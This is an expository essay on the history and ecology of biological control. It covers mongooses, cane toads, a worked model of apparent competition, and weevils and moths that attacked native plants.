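The case for using mongooses to control snakes rested on fights between the two animals. A Japanese zoologist, Professor Watase, had watched a mongoose catch a cobra in Sri Lanka and concluded that mongooses could exterminate the habu on Okinawa, where people released them in 1910. Such fights are little evidence of how often mongooses and snakes will meet once mongooses are released. Accounts of staged fights with the fer-de-lance in the Caribbean also conflict, with one reporting that the snake commonly killed the mongoose and another that the mongoose usually won. Hays and Conant are not sure that mongooses attack the fer-de-lance in the wild.

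The habu is active mostly at night, and mongooses by day. People released about 30 mongooses on Amami Oshima in the late 1970s, almost seventy years after the release on Okinawa. AFP's *Japanese island eradicates rabbit-killing mongoose* quotes a local official as saying that they rarely came into contact with the snakes. They instead ate Amami rabbits, an endangered species found only on Amami Oshima and one other island. By 2000 there were around 10,000 mongooses, according to The Standard's *Japanese island eradicates rabbit killing mongoose*. Japan's Ministry of the Environment has since removed them from Amami Oshima but not from Okinawa. The difference in active hours is a plausible reason for the failure, but as of 2007 nobody had studied the mongoose's effect on Okinawa's snakes, and the similar argument about rats turned out to be too simple.

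In Croatia the mongoose may have suppressed the horned viper, as people intended. In *Impact of the small Indian mongoose on native amphibians and reptiles*, Barun, Simberloff and Budinski (2010) surveyed reptiles and amphibians on the same six islands. They found no horned vipers on two of the islands with mongooses and few on the third. The viper was common only on Brač, the one mongoose-free island in the study where it had historically lived. The evidence is limited by having only one comparison island and no counts from before the mongooses arrived, but it is stronger than any evidence that mongooses suppressed the habu.

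The viper and the habu are native species, so importing a predator against them cannot be justified by enemy release. People wanted fewer venomous snakes near their homes and fields. On the Croatian islands, that also meant fewer harmless animals. The Balkan green lizard was missing or rare in the same places as the viper, and the other reptiles and amphibians were very scarce or absent on all three islands with mongooses.

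### What the mongoose destroyed

Writers have blamed the mongoose for many extinctions, but it could not have caused some of them. The St Croix racer, a snake, was last seen 25 years before anyone brought mongooses to St Croix. The orange-bellied racer disappeared from Nevis 21 years before the mongoose arrived there. The last record of the Jamaican poorwill, a ground-nesting bird, dates from 1859, 13 years before Espeut's animals reached Jamaica. Several other species said to have been wiped out by mongooses still survive, including two skinks on Trinidad and the Cuban solenodon, a large insect-eating mammal.

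Hays and Conant attribute only three extinctions to the mongoose with any confidence, and see room for doubt about each. The strongest case is the barred-wing rail of Fiji, which an observer described as common in 1875. The mongoose arrived in 1883, and within a few years the bird was gone. The case of the Jamaica petrel is less certain, because the reports of its abundance come from the late eighteenth century and it could have declined at any time in the following hundred years. The third is the Hispaniola racer, a snake.

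The evidence for local losses is better because islands without mongooses provide a comparison. Four ground-living bird species that were once common in Fiji vanished from every island with mongooses but survive on islands without them. Fiji's two largest skinks disappeared from its two biggest islands within a few years of the mongoose's arrival but survive elsewhere in the group. The Antiguan racer survives only on small islands off Antigua that have no mongooses. T. Case and D. T. Bolger walked survey lines on 18 Pacific islands and found nearly 100 times as many day-active lizards on the 11 without mongooses as on the seven with them.

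These comparisons are imperfect because planters took mongooses to islands where they grew sugar, which had usually lost more forest and gained more rats, cats and dogs than the islets nearby. Two reviewers of Caribbean reptiles disagree about how much this matters. R. W. Henderson thinks mongooses eliminated a few species in the Lesser Antilles, but that habitat destruction was more to blame on the larger islands. D. Corke, who examined seven islands in the Lesser Antilles, found no conclusive evidence that mongooses caused the decline of their reptiles.

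D. W. Nellis experimentally released five pairs of mongooses on a 5.5-hectare Caribbean island without making other changes to it. Within a year the ground lizard was gone. Geckos and prickly pear moths became more common, apparently because the lizard had been eating them or competing with them, and the prickly pear cactus population then crashed. The mongoose density was high, but parts of the Caribbean have held ten or more per hectare. A host range test could have identified the lizard as prey, but it would not have predicted the loss of the cactus.

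The evidence that mongooses caused native species to decline is weakest for mammals. Owl pellets show that three island shrews and a spiny rat still lived on Hispaniola in 1930, and all four are now thought extinct. The evidence against the mongoose there is largely a matter of timing, and the paper that presents it gives two different dates for the mongoose's arrival, 1895 and 1907. In Croatia, Barun and colleagues caught more than three times as many native small mammals on the islands without mongooses, but they could not separate the effect of mongooses from that of rats. The evidence is stronger for the Amami rabbit, because researchers linked its decline to the mongoose's spread across the island.

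Three probable extinctions is a low total for a predator on so many islands. Hays and Conant think this is because the mongoose arrived late, after rats, cats, dogs and farmers had done much of the damage and the most vulnerable species were gone. Some surviving species adjusted. The bridled quail dove on St Croix, thought extinct in 1921, started nesting in trees and became fairly common again. But the mongoose still keeps ground-nesting birds from recolonising their former habitat, and it eats the eggs and young of at least four endangered sea turtle species. In 1982 a government study on St Croix found that it killed 5 percent of leatherback hatchlings.

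The mongoose can also carry rabies. *Small Indian mongoose*, a factsheet from the Pacific islands' environment programme (SPREP), warns that infected mongooses can pass the disease to people and other animals, although transmission may be low. Caribbean governments responded to the risk by poisoning mongooses on a large scale, in Grenada in the mid-1970s and across Cuba between 1981 and 1985.

### How the planters changed their minds

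Farmers had their own reasons to turn against the mongoose. Espeut admitted in 1882 that it took poultry, though he argued that rats and snakes had taken more. Barbados passed a law to protect mongooses in 1881, but by 1905, Holmes reports, a new Act offered threepence for each dead one. The vice-president of the island's agricultural society complained that insect-eating birds, toads and lizards had become rare in the cane fields, and that insects were now causing heavy losses of sugar. Trinidad had banned further imports of mongooses in 1899 and offered a reward for killing those already there.

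The complaint about insects is plausible, since a predator that eats insect-eaters can increase the number of insects. But it can also eat the insects itself, and nobody measured the net effect. A more famous charge was that the mongoose had caused a plague of ticks in Jamaica by killing birds and lizards. Holmes finds no compelling evidence for this. Cattle farming was growing quickly in the 1890s, imported cattle probably brought ticks, and large herds gave the ticks plenty to feed on. Several officials later claimed that the ticks were killing the mongooses and restoring the balance of nature. But when the parasitologist Robert Newstead investigated in 1908–09, he found the mongooses remarkably free of ticks. Holmes thinks the story spread because it let the people who had backed the introduction believe that the damage would repair itself.

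The mongoose probably benefited farming in some cane fields, though losses of poultry and perhaps insect damage reduced that benefit by an unknown amount. By one estimate, rats had been taking about a fifth of the crop on large Jamaican estates, so the benefit may well have outweighed the harm to sugar planters for a time. It did not last, because better poisons eventually controlled the rats instead. No such benefit to wildlife is on record, and several species lost most of their range.

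### Why Queensland wanted toads

Espeut had dismissed the cane toad as a nuisance, but fifty years later it had an excellent reputation. Sugar scientists had carried it from Jamaica and Barbados to Puerto Rico, where beetle grubs were damaging the cane. In 1932, at an international congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico, Raquel Dexter presented a paper on using the toad against the grubs. Arthur Bell, a plant pathologist at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, heard it and took the news home. That year sugar growers moved 150 toads to Hawaii, and favourable reports followed from there too.

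Queensland had good reason to be interested because grubs had been killing cane there since the 1880s by eating its roots. The Bureau's entomologists had spent about 25 years looking for a remedy, trying insecticides, soil fumigation, fungi, native insects and collecting the pests by hand. Some of these methods worked but cost too much. Biological control had also just succeeded in Australia, where an Argentinian moth was clearing huge areas of introduced prickly pear. According to The Conversation, the toad had the support of a published paper, international scientific review, the national science council, the sugar industry, the state premier and eventually the prime minister.

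Reginald Mungomery, a Bureau entomologist, caught 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935. All but one survived the journey to Gordonvale, near Cairns, where they arrived on 22 June and bred in a specially built enclosure. On 19 August, the Bureau released 2,400 of their young in the surrounding district. More releases followed around Cairns and Innisfail. The Bureau had tested its earlier remedies with some care, but PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* cites the historian Peter Griggs, who found no evidence that it had checked whether the toads would eat the local cane beetles or what else they might do.

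Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, objected publicly. He warned that the toad had no enemies in Australia, would eat almost anything and bred all year, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Fellow scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias". But he persuaded the federal health authorities, who banned further releases in December 1935. The Bureau and the cane growers then lobbied the Queensland government, which pressured the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. He lifted the ban in September 1936, and the Bureau sent its toads to cane districts across the state.

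The ban lasted nine months. It could not have undone the first releases, because toads were already breeding in the wild around Gordonvale and could leave the area on their own, but it might have slowed their spread down the coast.

The Conversation blames the consensus for discouraging questions. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the missing test was also very simple. Keeping a few toads and cane beetles in a cage for an evening would have answered the most obvious question about diet, whether the toads would eat the beetles. Mungomery had both animals at hand, but the people who wanted the toad had a reason not to wait.

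### A native pest and an absent benefit

The grubs were the larvae of up to 13 beetle species native to Australia. Enemy release was irrelevant here, as it was with the vipers, because the ants and lizards that ate the beetles were still there. The beetles had become pests because people had planted large fields of a crop whose roots the grubs could eat. The toad had no history with these beetles either. It comes from Central and South America and southern Texas, and the beetles it had supposedly controlled in Puerto Rico and Hawaii were different species.

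The toad was also poorly suited to catching the beetles. The grubs feed on roots underground, where toads do not dig for them, and the adults fly, so a toad could catch only those that landed on the ground within its reach.

For 85 years nobody properly checked whether the release had worked. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, analysed sugar production and found that it did not rise significantly after the toads arrived. Sugar production is an indirect measure because weather, fertiliser and cane varieties also affect it, so a small reduction in beetles might not show up. But growers had lobbied for a benefit large enough to detect in the harvest. The National Museum of Australia says that the toads had no appreciable effect on the cane beetles, which growers now control with chemicals.

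Shine and colleagues suggest three ways in which toads might even have helped the beetles, or at least harmed the cane:

- Toads eat ants, and some of those ants eat cane beetles.
- Toads poison monitor lizards, which also eat the beetles.
- Toads may have increased the numbers of crop-eating rodents, which can eat toads without ill effect.

These are possible explanations for the lack of benefit, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Counting beetles in toad stomachs would not have shown whether toads reduced beetle numbers, because a toad could eat a fair number of beetles and still leave more alive if it also removed predators that would have eaten more.

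### Harm by being eaten

Unlike the mongoose and the wolfsnail, which did their damage by eating native animals, the cane toad does most of its damage by poisoning the animals that eat it. Its eggs, tadpoles and adults are all toxic, and Australia has no native toads. Large predators used to eating frogs mistake the toad for another frog and may die after biting it. This is not non-target attack in the sense used so far, because the toad is the prey, and even a thorough study of its host range would have missed the danger.

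The yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard of tropical Australia, has suffered some of the worst losses. Its populations fell by more than 90 percent when toads arrived, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, and it remains rare where toads live. Most surveyed sites show no sign of recovery, even where toads have been present for up to 80 years. Downie (2023) also describes a decline in the northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial.

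The lace monitor, a related lizard that lives along the east coast, did much better. Its numbers also drop when toads first arrive, but it is still common at many sites toads colonised long ago. *Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards* describes the long-term effect on its numbers as apparently minor. Someone who surveyed the lizards for only the first few years would have expected both monitors to remain scarce. From the start, wolf spiders and estuarine crocodiles can tolerate the toad's poison, and the native water rat avoids the most toxic parts of the toad.

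The deaths of predators help some of their prey. Of these, the rodents in the cane fields mattered to growers, though Shine and colleagues propose the rodent increase as part of their explanation and do not report a separate count. Monitors also eat carrion, so when they die, dead kangaroos and other carcasses remain for longer. *The impact of cane toads in Australia*, by Cane Toads in Oz, also describes harm to cattle farmers. Toads eat the dung beetles that break up cattle droppings, and the intact dung kills the grass beneath it over significant areas.

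The first survey of the cane toad's effects on native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the toad's release and twenty-five years after Western Australia listed it as vermin. By then many places had no record of what had lived there before the toad. Rick Shine, who has led much of the later research, accepts that the toad's effects have been profound but says they are sometimes hard to separate from natural changes in ecosystems that few people had studied. The figures for monitor lizards are more reliable than most because researchers counted the lizards as the toads arrived.

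The toad's overall effect is much easier to judge than the mongoose's. It brought farmers no detectable benefit and may have harmed them through its effects on rodents, ants and pasture. The beetles went on eating cane roots, while the toad caused severe losses among wildlife well away from any cane field, which the beetles had never done.

### Toads that got faster

Cane toads now occupy over 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia, most of which has never grown sugar. The Invasive Animals Cooperative Research Centre earlier estimated that their range was expanding by 27 to 50 kilometres a year, with up to 2,000 toads per hectare in some newly colonised areas. The National Museum of Australia now puts the front's westward advance at 40 to 60 kilometres a year. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that toads are relatively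 sedentary in Hawaii, where the Australian toads came from, and that those at Australia's western front disperse much faster than those elsewhere in the country.

Part of the reason is evolution, which can make toads at the front faster even if speed does not help them survive. Toads at the edge of the range are there because they or their parents travelled further than the rest, and they breed with the other fast travellers nearby. If the tendency to travel is inherited, their young will on average be faster than the general population, and the fastest of those will form the next edge. Over many generations, this sorts the population by speed. Downie reports that toads at the front move faster and have longer limbs.

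Another possible explanation is that northern Australia is easier for toads to cross. To separate the effect of the landscape from inherited differences, researchers collected toads from different parts of Australia, bred them in captivity and compared the young, which had all grown up in similar conditions. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* describes how many of the differences in body shape, physiology and behaviour persisted, so they are at least partly inherited. The landscape may still account for some of the toads' speed. The southern front has advanced slowly down the coast of Queensland and New South Wales, and people have carried toads ahead of it both by accident and on purpose.

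Mungomery could have studied the toads in Hawaii for years and still badly underestimated how fast they would cross Australia, because the toads that reached Western Australia moved faster than their ancestors, the 101 toads in his enclosure.

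## How a pest can keep its enemy numerous

The wolfsnail, the mongoose and the cane toad mostly ate food other than their targets. But a control agent that does eat its target can also endanger native species, because the pest may feed more agents than the native species can withstand. Ecologists call this apparent competition, in which one prey species harms another by feeding an enemy they share. Holt (1977), in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities*, chose the name because someone who overlooked the predator would think the two prey species were competing.

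The idea predates its name, and Holt and Bonsall (2017), in *Apparent Competition*, trace it to a 1924 discussion of fishing by the ecologist A. J. Lotka. Where a rare fish is the only catch, its scarcity protects it because fishing for it isn't profitable. If a common fish lives in the same water, trawlers keep going out and catch the rare fish too.

Newfoundland may provide an example on land. Arctic hares once lived in the island's forests as well as on its tundra, but they disappeared from the forests after people introduced the snowshoe hare. The snowshoe hares fed a growing population of lynx, which may have killed off the arctic hares there, although the loss looked like the result of competition between the two species. Later studies attributed more of the loss to red foxes. The arctic hares survive in rocky parts of the tundra, where they can escape predators.

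### One control agent and two prey

Holt's model describes how the numbers of a predator and its prey change over time. With one pest, one native species and one control agent, and in slightly simpler notation than his, it has three equations:

Pest: dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − aPA

Native species: dN/dt = rₙN(1 − N/Kₙ) − aₙNA

Control agent: dA/dt = A(eaP + eₙaₙN − m)

- P, N and A are the numbers of pests, native animals and control agents per hectare.
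- r is the pest's yearly growth rate when it is rare and nothing is eating it.
- K is the pest's carrying capacity, the number at which it stops increasing for lack of food or space.
- a is the attack rate, roughly the fraction of the pests that one control agent kills in a year.
- e is the number of new control agents produced for each pest eaten.
- m is the control agent's yearly death rate.
- rₙ, Kₙ, aₙ and eₙ are the same quantities for the native species.

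Suppose first that the pest is the only prey. The control agent's numbers hold steady when births equal deaths, so eaP = m, and the pest settles at P = m/(ea). The pest's numbers hold steady when its growth equals its losses, so r(1 − P/K) = aA. Putting the first result into the second gives the number of control agents:

A = (r/a)(1 − m/(eaK))

When a few native animals are added, each control agent kills them at the rate aₙ, so they increase only if rₙ is greater than aₙA. Holt showed that the same condition determines whether the native species persists. Its carrying capacity doesn't matter, so in the long run a native species that starts out abundant is no safer than a rare one.

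The model assumes that food is the only limit on the control agent, that attack rates stay constant, and that the pest and the native species do not compete. It also assumes that all three species mix evenly, with nowhere to hide, and that their numbers eventually stabilize.

### Why a partly effective control agent can be the worst

In an invented example, r = 2, K = 1,000, e = 0.2 and m = 1 for the pest and its enemy, and rₙ = 0.2 and aₙ = 0.005 for a native species that is too scarce to add much to the enemy's food. The native species can then withstand up to 0.2/0.005 = 40 control agents per hectare. The table compares control agents that differ only in how well they catch the pest.

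| Attack rate on the pest (a) | Pests left | Control agents | Native death rate from attack (aₙA) | Native numbers, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0055 | 909 | 33 | 0.165 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 0.500 | none |
| 0.02 | 250 | 75 | 0.375 | none |
| 0.05 | 100 | 36 | 0.180 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 19 | 0.095 | 53% |

At a = 0.01, the control agent halves the pest population, which a farmer might count as a partial success, but the native species dies out. At a = 0.1, the agent cuts the pest population by 95 percent and the native species survives, though it loses nearly half its numbers.

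Control agents live on the pest's surplus, the young it produces each year beyond those needed to replace natural losses. A pest population of 500 per hectare produces a surplus of 500 a year, enough to support 100 control agents. A population of 50 produces only 95, enough for 19. The surplus is also small when the pest is close to its carrying capacity, K, because of crowding. In terms of the pest's numbers, P, the formula becomes A = (re/m)P(1 − P/K), which is highest when P is half of K. In this example, any control agent that holds the pest between about 113 and 887 per hectare eliminates the native species.

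A richer habitat makes the problem worse in the middle of this range. If planting more crops doubles the pest's carrying capacity to 2,000, the density of the control agent with a = 0.01 rises from 100 to 150 per hectare, while the density of the one with a = 0.1 barely changes.

Pearson and Callaway (2005) argue in *Indirect nontarget effects of host-specific biological control agents* that harm to other species rises with the control agent's abundance. Because moderately successful agents will be the most abundant, they conclude that a safe agent has to be effective as well as specialised. They are also concerned about specialists that do not attack native species but become food for other animals, such as the gall flies that mice eat.

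The table is based on the assumption that a control agent that is better at catching the pest is no better at catching the native species. If aₙ rises in step with a, the result reverses, and the better hunter is more dangerous to the native species. For example, if aₙ is always half of a, the native species' death rate from attack rises from 0.5 at a = 0.01 to 0.95 at a = 0.1, even though there are far fewer control agents. The warning about partly effective control agents therefore applies when candidates differ mainly in their skill at catching the pest, and it does not justify releasing a voracious generalist.

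A feeding test alone therefore can't measure the danger, because it estimates something like aₙ but not A. *Parallel concepts and future opportunities across the biological control and invasion sciences* (Cuthbert, Baso and colleagues) describes two scores that use almost the same calculation to combine feeding rate with abundance. One ranks control agents by how well they are expected to suppress a pest, and the other ranks invaders by how much damage they are expected to do.

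In *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses*, Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2025) modelled the cassava mealybug in Africa and two parasitic wasps imported from the Americas to attack it. In their simulations, *Anagyrus lopezi*, helped by rain and a fungal disease, suppressed the mealybug to very low levels and almost displaced the other wasp, *A. diversicornis*, which was only partly effective. When they ran the model without *A. lopezi*, *A. diversicornis* became abundant but did not give economic control.

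A control agent can also move from the effective end of the table to the middle. Mills describes how a successful programme in New Zealand began to fail after the Argentine stem weevil evolved resistance to an introduced parasitic wasp in as little as seven years. Holt had worked out more generally that when an enemy takes more than half of a prey species' potential growth, prey that evolve to escape more often will support more enemies, which harms other prey. In the table, a fall in a from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the control agent's density from 19 to 75 per hectare and eliminates the native species. It is doubtful that the wasp followed this pattern, because a weevil that kills the wasp's eggs also wastes them.

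Mills puts the failure rate at 74 percent for natural enemies used against insects and other arthropods. Many of the failed agents presumably never established, and an agent that dies out can do little lasting harm. The worrying failures are agents that stay numerous while the pest does too.

### Before the pest falls

The table shows only long-run population levels. When a control agent is first released, the pest is at its peak, so the agent has far more food than it will ever have again and can multiply well past its long-run level before the food runs out.

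In the model, if one effective control agent (a = 0.1) per hectare arrives among 1,000 pests, the agents increase to nearly 180 per hectare within the first year, more than nine times the 19 that the pest can support in the long run. The pest then collapses and the control agents starve.

How far a native species declines depends on its growth rate and the rate at which it is attacked. The slow-breeding species in the example falls to about 45 percent of its original numbers, only a little below its long-run level, because the surplus control agents starve before they can kill many more. A native species that grows five times as fast and suffers five times the attack rate (rₙ = 1, aₙ = 0.025) can also withstand 40 control agents and has the same long-run numbers, but it drops to roughly 4 percent of its original numbers within about two years, which a small population might not survive.

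Holt and Bonsall describe the same danger in general terms. Prey that are attacked at high rates can face a higher risk of extinction during this period, even when the long-run calculation shows every species surviving. *The risks of biocontrol* is about temporary effects of this kind. They are a reason to consider the lowest population a native species may reach as well as its eventual average, and they weaken the case that a highly effective control agent is safe.

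### When native prey take over

A specialist like the vedalia beetle usually starves before it finds the last of its prey. *Effects and biological consequences of the predator-mediated apparent competition I* (2025) explains that a second prey species removes that limit, because the predator can live on one species while it wipes out the other.

In the model, the control agent's population holds steady when eaP + eₙaₙN equals m. If native prey alone can supply all of m, the agent will persist even if the pest disappears. The abundant native species then sustains the agent as the pest once did, and rarer native species suffer from the continued predation. This probably helps explain why wolfsnails were still living in valleys long after the *Partula* had gone.

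Several prey species together can also eliminate another that would have survived alongside any one of them. Holt's calculations suggest that the predator doesn't need a very broad diet for this to happen. Suppose the prey species are identical, and the predator would halve the numbers of any one of them if it ate nothing else. Adding a second species then raises the predator's numbers by 50 percent. Going from ten species to a thousand adds only about 5 percent, because with ten the predator is already keeping all of them scarce.

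The same effect can help control the pest, as the early supporters of generalists expected. *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* describes an experiment among grape vines, where Pacific spider mites damage the crop and Willamette mites do little economic harm. Releasing predatory mites and Willamette mites together significantly reduced the Pacific mites, but releasing either one alone did not.

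*Linking risk and efficacy in biological control host–parasitoid models* reports simulations in which a parasitic insect attacked a pest and a non-target species. Even a low level of attack on the non-target species could improve control of the pest. But if the insect had few eggs and laid many of them in non-target hosts that resisted infection, pest control became much worse and the risk to those hosts rose.

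### Adding competition for food

Holt left out direct competition to study the predator's effect by itself. Noonburg and Byers (2005) added it back in *More Harm Than Good*. In their main case, an invader and a native species eat the same food, and a native predator eats both. They asked when this predator would drive the native species extinct, although biologists usually welcome it for holding back the invader.

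The answer depends on the predator's preference, which they define as its attack rate on the invader divided by its attack rate on the native species:

- If the preference is low, the invader adds too little to the predator's numbers to matter, and both prey can survive.
- If it is intermediate, the invader feeds enough predators to eliminate the native species.
- If it is high, the predator eliminates the invader.

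They measured the risk as the share of the predator's possible preference values that lead to the native species' extinction, among those that let the invader establish. Their approximate formula, which somewhat overstates the risk, gives a share of 0.6 in their basic example. The share rises to 0.9 if the shared food grows four times as fast, and falls to 0.4 if the predator's death rate rises by half. The danger is therefore greatest in productive places with long-lived predators. The formula can be used without estimating the predator's preference, which is hard to measure early in an invasion, when the predator has little experience of the new prey.

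Biological control reverses this case, because the predator is the newcomer and people want it to prefer the invader. Noonburg and Byers consider a native species that the pest would drive out without intervention. A control agent that strongly attacks the native species endangers it, especially if that species is a weak competitor. But a weak attack could help the native species, because the extra food could support enough control agents to eliminate the pest. Noonburg and Byers do not recommend looser standards, because nobody could reliably pick a control agent that attacks the native species just enough.

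### Where the model breaks down

Refuges are the simplest exception. If every prey species has somewhere safe for a certain number of individuals, the predator can't eliminate any of them. But if only the pest has a refuge, the native species can fare worse, because the pest keeps producing young that leave the refuge and feed the predator. Holt found that a refuge could even reverse which of two prey species eliminated the other.

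Predators may also switch to whichever prey is most common. This eases predation on a native species when it is rare, and if the predator then ignores it completely, predation can't wipe it out. Apparent competition may still keep its numbers low. Switching is less reliable protection when populations rise and fall sharply. Holt and Bonsall cite models in which it made the swings worse and led to extinctions.

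Learning can also protect prey. Some parasitic insects tend to return to the kind of host they grew up in, which makes it easier for two host species to coexist. Prey can also reduce the attack rate by spending less time in the open when predators are common. Black rats on Croatian islands with mongooses seem to have done this by no longer being active during the day. But an animal that has never met such a predator may not respond in time.

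When predators gather where the pest is dense, they harm native prey nearby but relieve those in the places they left. Predatory snails, for example, gathered around patches of the invasive Asian nest mussel and then ate the native clams nearby. In other cases, a vulnerable species survives by moving to new patches before its enemy arrives. Space also matters in the worked example, where the pest falls far below one animal per hectare in the crash after the overshoot. Its survival then depends on stragglers and on arrivals from elsewhere, which the equations leave out.

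A larger predator or fights over territory, rather than a shortage of food, may keep the control agent's numbers down. If so, extra pests won't produce many more control agents, and the harm to native prey shrinks or disappears. In the short run, a pest can also protect native prey by keeping the control agent busy. Whiteflies in greenhouses, for instance, temporarily reduced mite attacks on western flower thrips.

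Mills objects more broadly that seasons, weather and farm work disturb real populations so often that they may never settle at the values in the table. He adds that theory has given practitioners few useful rules, and that many control agents have kept pests scarce for decades, although such strong suppression should be unstable according to the models. The formula for A is therefore better for comparing candidates than for forecasting their numbers.

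### Tests with real animals

Experiments provide good evidence that apparent competition happens. In one laboratory study that Holt and Bonsall describe, Mediterranean flour moths and Indian mealmoths each survived with the same species of parasitic wasp in separate cages. When the researchers joined the cages so that the wasp could move between them, the flour moth quickly died out, even though the moths could not compete directly. This happened repeatedly. The simple model correctly predicted the extinction, but it also predicted that the winning moth would be the one that supported more wasps on average, which did not seem to be the case.

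Field experiments have mostly supported this idea. On the Åland Islands, off Finland, researchers added cocoons of one parasitic insect to places where another lived. The two did not compete, but they shared an enemy, and the resident species declined sharply the following year. In a tropical forest, researchers removed two kinds of leaf-mining insect, and parasites attacked the remaining species much less the next year. In a study of leaf miners on oak, however, changing the numbers of one species produced signs that it was helping the others.

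The most ambitious test is *Apparent competition drives community-wide parasitism rates and changes in host abundance*. Ecologists worked out how much each plant-eating insect species in native and plantation forests shared its parasites with the others, then reduced caterpillar numbers with an insecticide. They could use the shared parasites and the changes in the other species to predict how each species' numbers would change. Apparent competition accounted for up to 31 percent of the variation in abundance, which is a lot for an indirect effect in a wild forest, though most of the variation had other causes.

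None of these experiments compared weak and strong control agents against the same pest, so they support the mechanism but don't test the claim that partly effective agents do the most harm. Testing that claim outside a cage would be hard to justify, because it would mean releasing an agent expected to be dangerous.

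## Insects that moved on to native species or new regions

The best-documented insects released for biocontrol did their damage in different ways. A weevil attacked native relatives of the weeds it was meant to eat. A moth reached a region where its food plants were native. A fly and a ladybird had such wide diets that they hardly depended on their targets. Two gall flies attacked no native plant but became food for mice.

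### A weevil and its target's relatives

By the 1960s, musk thistle and other Eurasian thistles were weeds on North American rangeland. In 1969, entomologists began releasing *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a Eurasian weevil whose larvae feed inside thistle flower heads and destroy the seeds. The weevil reduced musk thistle's seed crop by over 90 percent in some places.

Unlike Queensland's sugar scientists, the people behind this release had tested what their control agent ate, mainly to see whether it would harm crops. It did not. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003) report in *Nontarget Effects* that adults accepted 12 of 16 European thistles in one test. In another, larvae completed their development on all four European species, including two from the genus *Cirsium*. The testers offered the weevil only one of North America's more than 90 native *Cirsium* thistles, and it sometimes ate the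 leaves.

The testers expected some attacks on native thistles but little harm, because the weevil generally preferred musk thistle, did worse on *Cirsium*, and would find the native plants thinly scattered. Some ranchers considered damage to native thistles a bonus. By 2001, the weevil was using 22 native species. In California it developed on 17 of them, including three rare ones. Weevils from some native thistles there were larger than those from musk thistle and its close relatives, although *Cirsium* had produced smaller weevils in the laboratory.

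The best evidence of population-level harm comes from Platte thistle, a sparse native of the sand prairies in and around Nebraska. Each plant flowers once and dies, and its seeds don't survive in the soil from year to year, so the population depends on each year's new seeds. Svata Louda began tracking marked plants on one Nebraska prairie in 1990. The weevil arrived there in 1993, even though no Eurasian thistles grew on the site. By 1996, flower heads with weevils produced about five viable seeds each, compared with about 35 in heads without them.

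Rose, Louda and Rees (2005), in *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*, used 11 years of these records to estimate how a plant's size and the damage to it affected its growth, survival and seed production, then built a model of the whole population. With no insects eating the flower heads, the population would multiply by 1.38 a year. Native insects cut this to 1.05. The weevil pushed it below 1 in every year after 1995, and a population whose rate stays below 1 eventually disappears.

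That calculation assumes that a fixed share of seeds become seedlings. In the field, a seed was more likely to become a seedling when there were fewer seeds. When Rose and colleagues allowed for this, the model population settled at up to 69 percent below its level with native insects alone, instead of dying out.

The result also depends on how the weevils distribute their eggs. In the model, each egg reduces a plant's remaining seeds by about 2 percent. If two similar plants receive 50 eggs each, both keep about 37 percent of their seeds. If one plant receives all 100, it keeps 14 percent and the other keeps all of its seeds, for an average of 57 percent. Real weevils crowd their eggs onto a few plants. If they spread them evenly, the model predicts that the plant population would fall by as much as 95 percent.

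The study covered a single prairie, with no weevil-free site for comparison, and thistle numbers there had varied a lot before 1993. Their steady decline also began while weevils were still scarce, so something else may have started it. But the weevil is the obvious explanation for the missing seeds, and earlier experiments had shown that seed shortages limit this thistle's numbers. Extinction is less certain, because field observations suggest that the weevils attacked Platte thistle less as it became rare and turned to the later-flowering wavyleaf thistle.

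Other native thistles may be at risk. *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant* (2005) reports that the weevil showed no significant preference for musk thistle over the threatened Pitcher's thistle in laboratory tests. One population of Ownbey's thistle, a rare plant of the Colorado–Utah–Wyoming border region, remained stable for eight years despite damage to its flowers. However, *Population Sizes, Rhinocyllus conicus Use, and Patterns of Genetic Variation* (2019) reports that the weevil was using the species more in Wyoming and that there were fewer plants in 2015–16 than estimated for 1998. The causes of the decline are unknown.

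Testing an insect on native thistles does not always protect them. *Larinus planus*, another European weevil, reached the United States by accident, and in 1990 a Canadian researcher tested it on native species. It laid eggs on two of them, but no adults emerged, and he concluded that it was unlikely to build up significant populations on native thistles. State and federal agencies then spread it through the West to control Canada thistle. In Colorado it destroyed 75 percent of the main seed-producing heads of Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native. Louda and colleagues report no sign of it on the Canada thistle nearby.

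### A moth that crossed the Caribbean

The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was clearing prickly pear from Australia when Queensland imported cane toads. Its caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads and hollow them out. Australians released it in 1926, and *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* credits it with eliminating about 25 million hectares of prickly pear. Cochineal insects helped by attacking other parts of the plant.

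The moth eats nearly every species of prickly pear but develops on few other plants. This made it a safe choice for Australia, which has no native prickly pears. In 1957 people released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis, partly to control native cacti that were a nuisance to cattle owners. By 1960 the cacti had become less dense, as supporters of the release had wanted. Nobody considered the effects on conservation before the release or studied them afterwards.

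After its release on Nevis, the moth spread from there and other islands across much of the Caribbean. American officials had considered importing it in the 1960s but decided against it, partly to protect Mexico's prickly pear growers and partly because livestock and wildlife use the cacti. The moth nevertheless turned up in Florida in 1989. It may have flown there, blown in on a storm, or travelled with imported cacti or in a passenger's luggage. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* warns that risk assessors do not routinely consider whether a species will spread beyond its intended range.

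In Florida the moth develops on five of the six native prickly pears that researchers have studied. It damaged up to 90 percent of the plants in one study of the common species *Opuntia stricta*, and 15 percent of the monitored plants died. It has also hindered efforts to restore *O. spinosissima*, a rare cactus that had already lost much of its habitat. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) rated the potential harm to this cactus as "massive", the highest of five levels.

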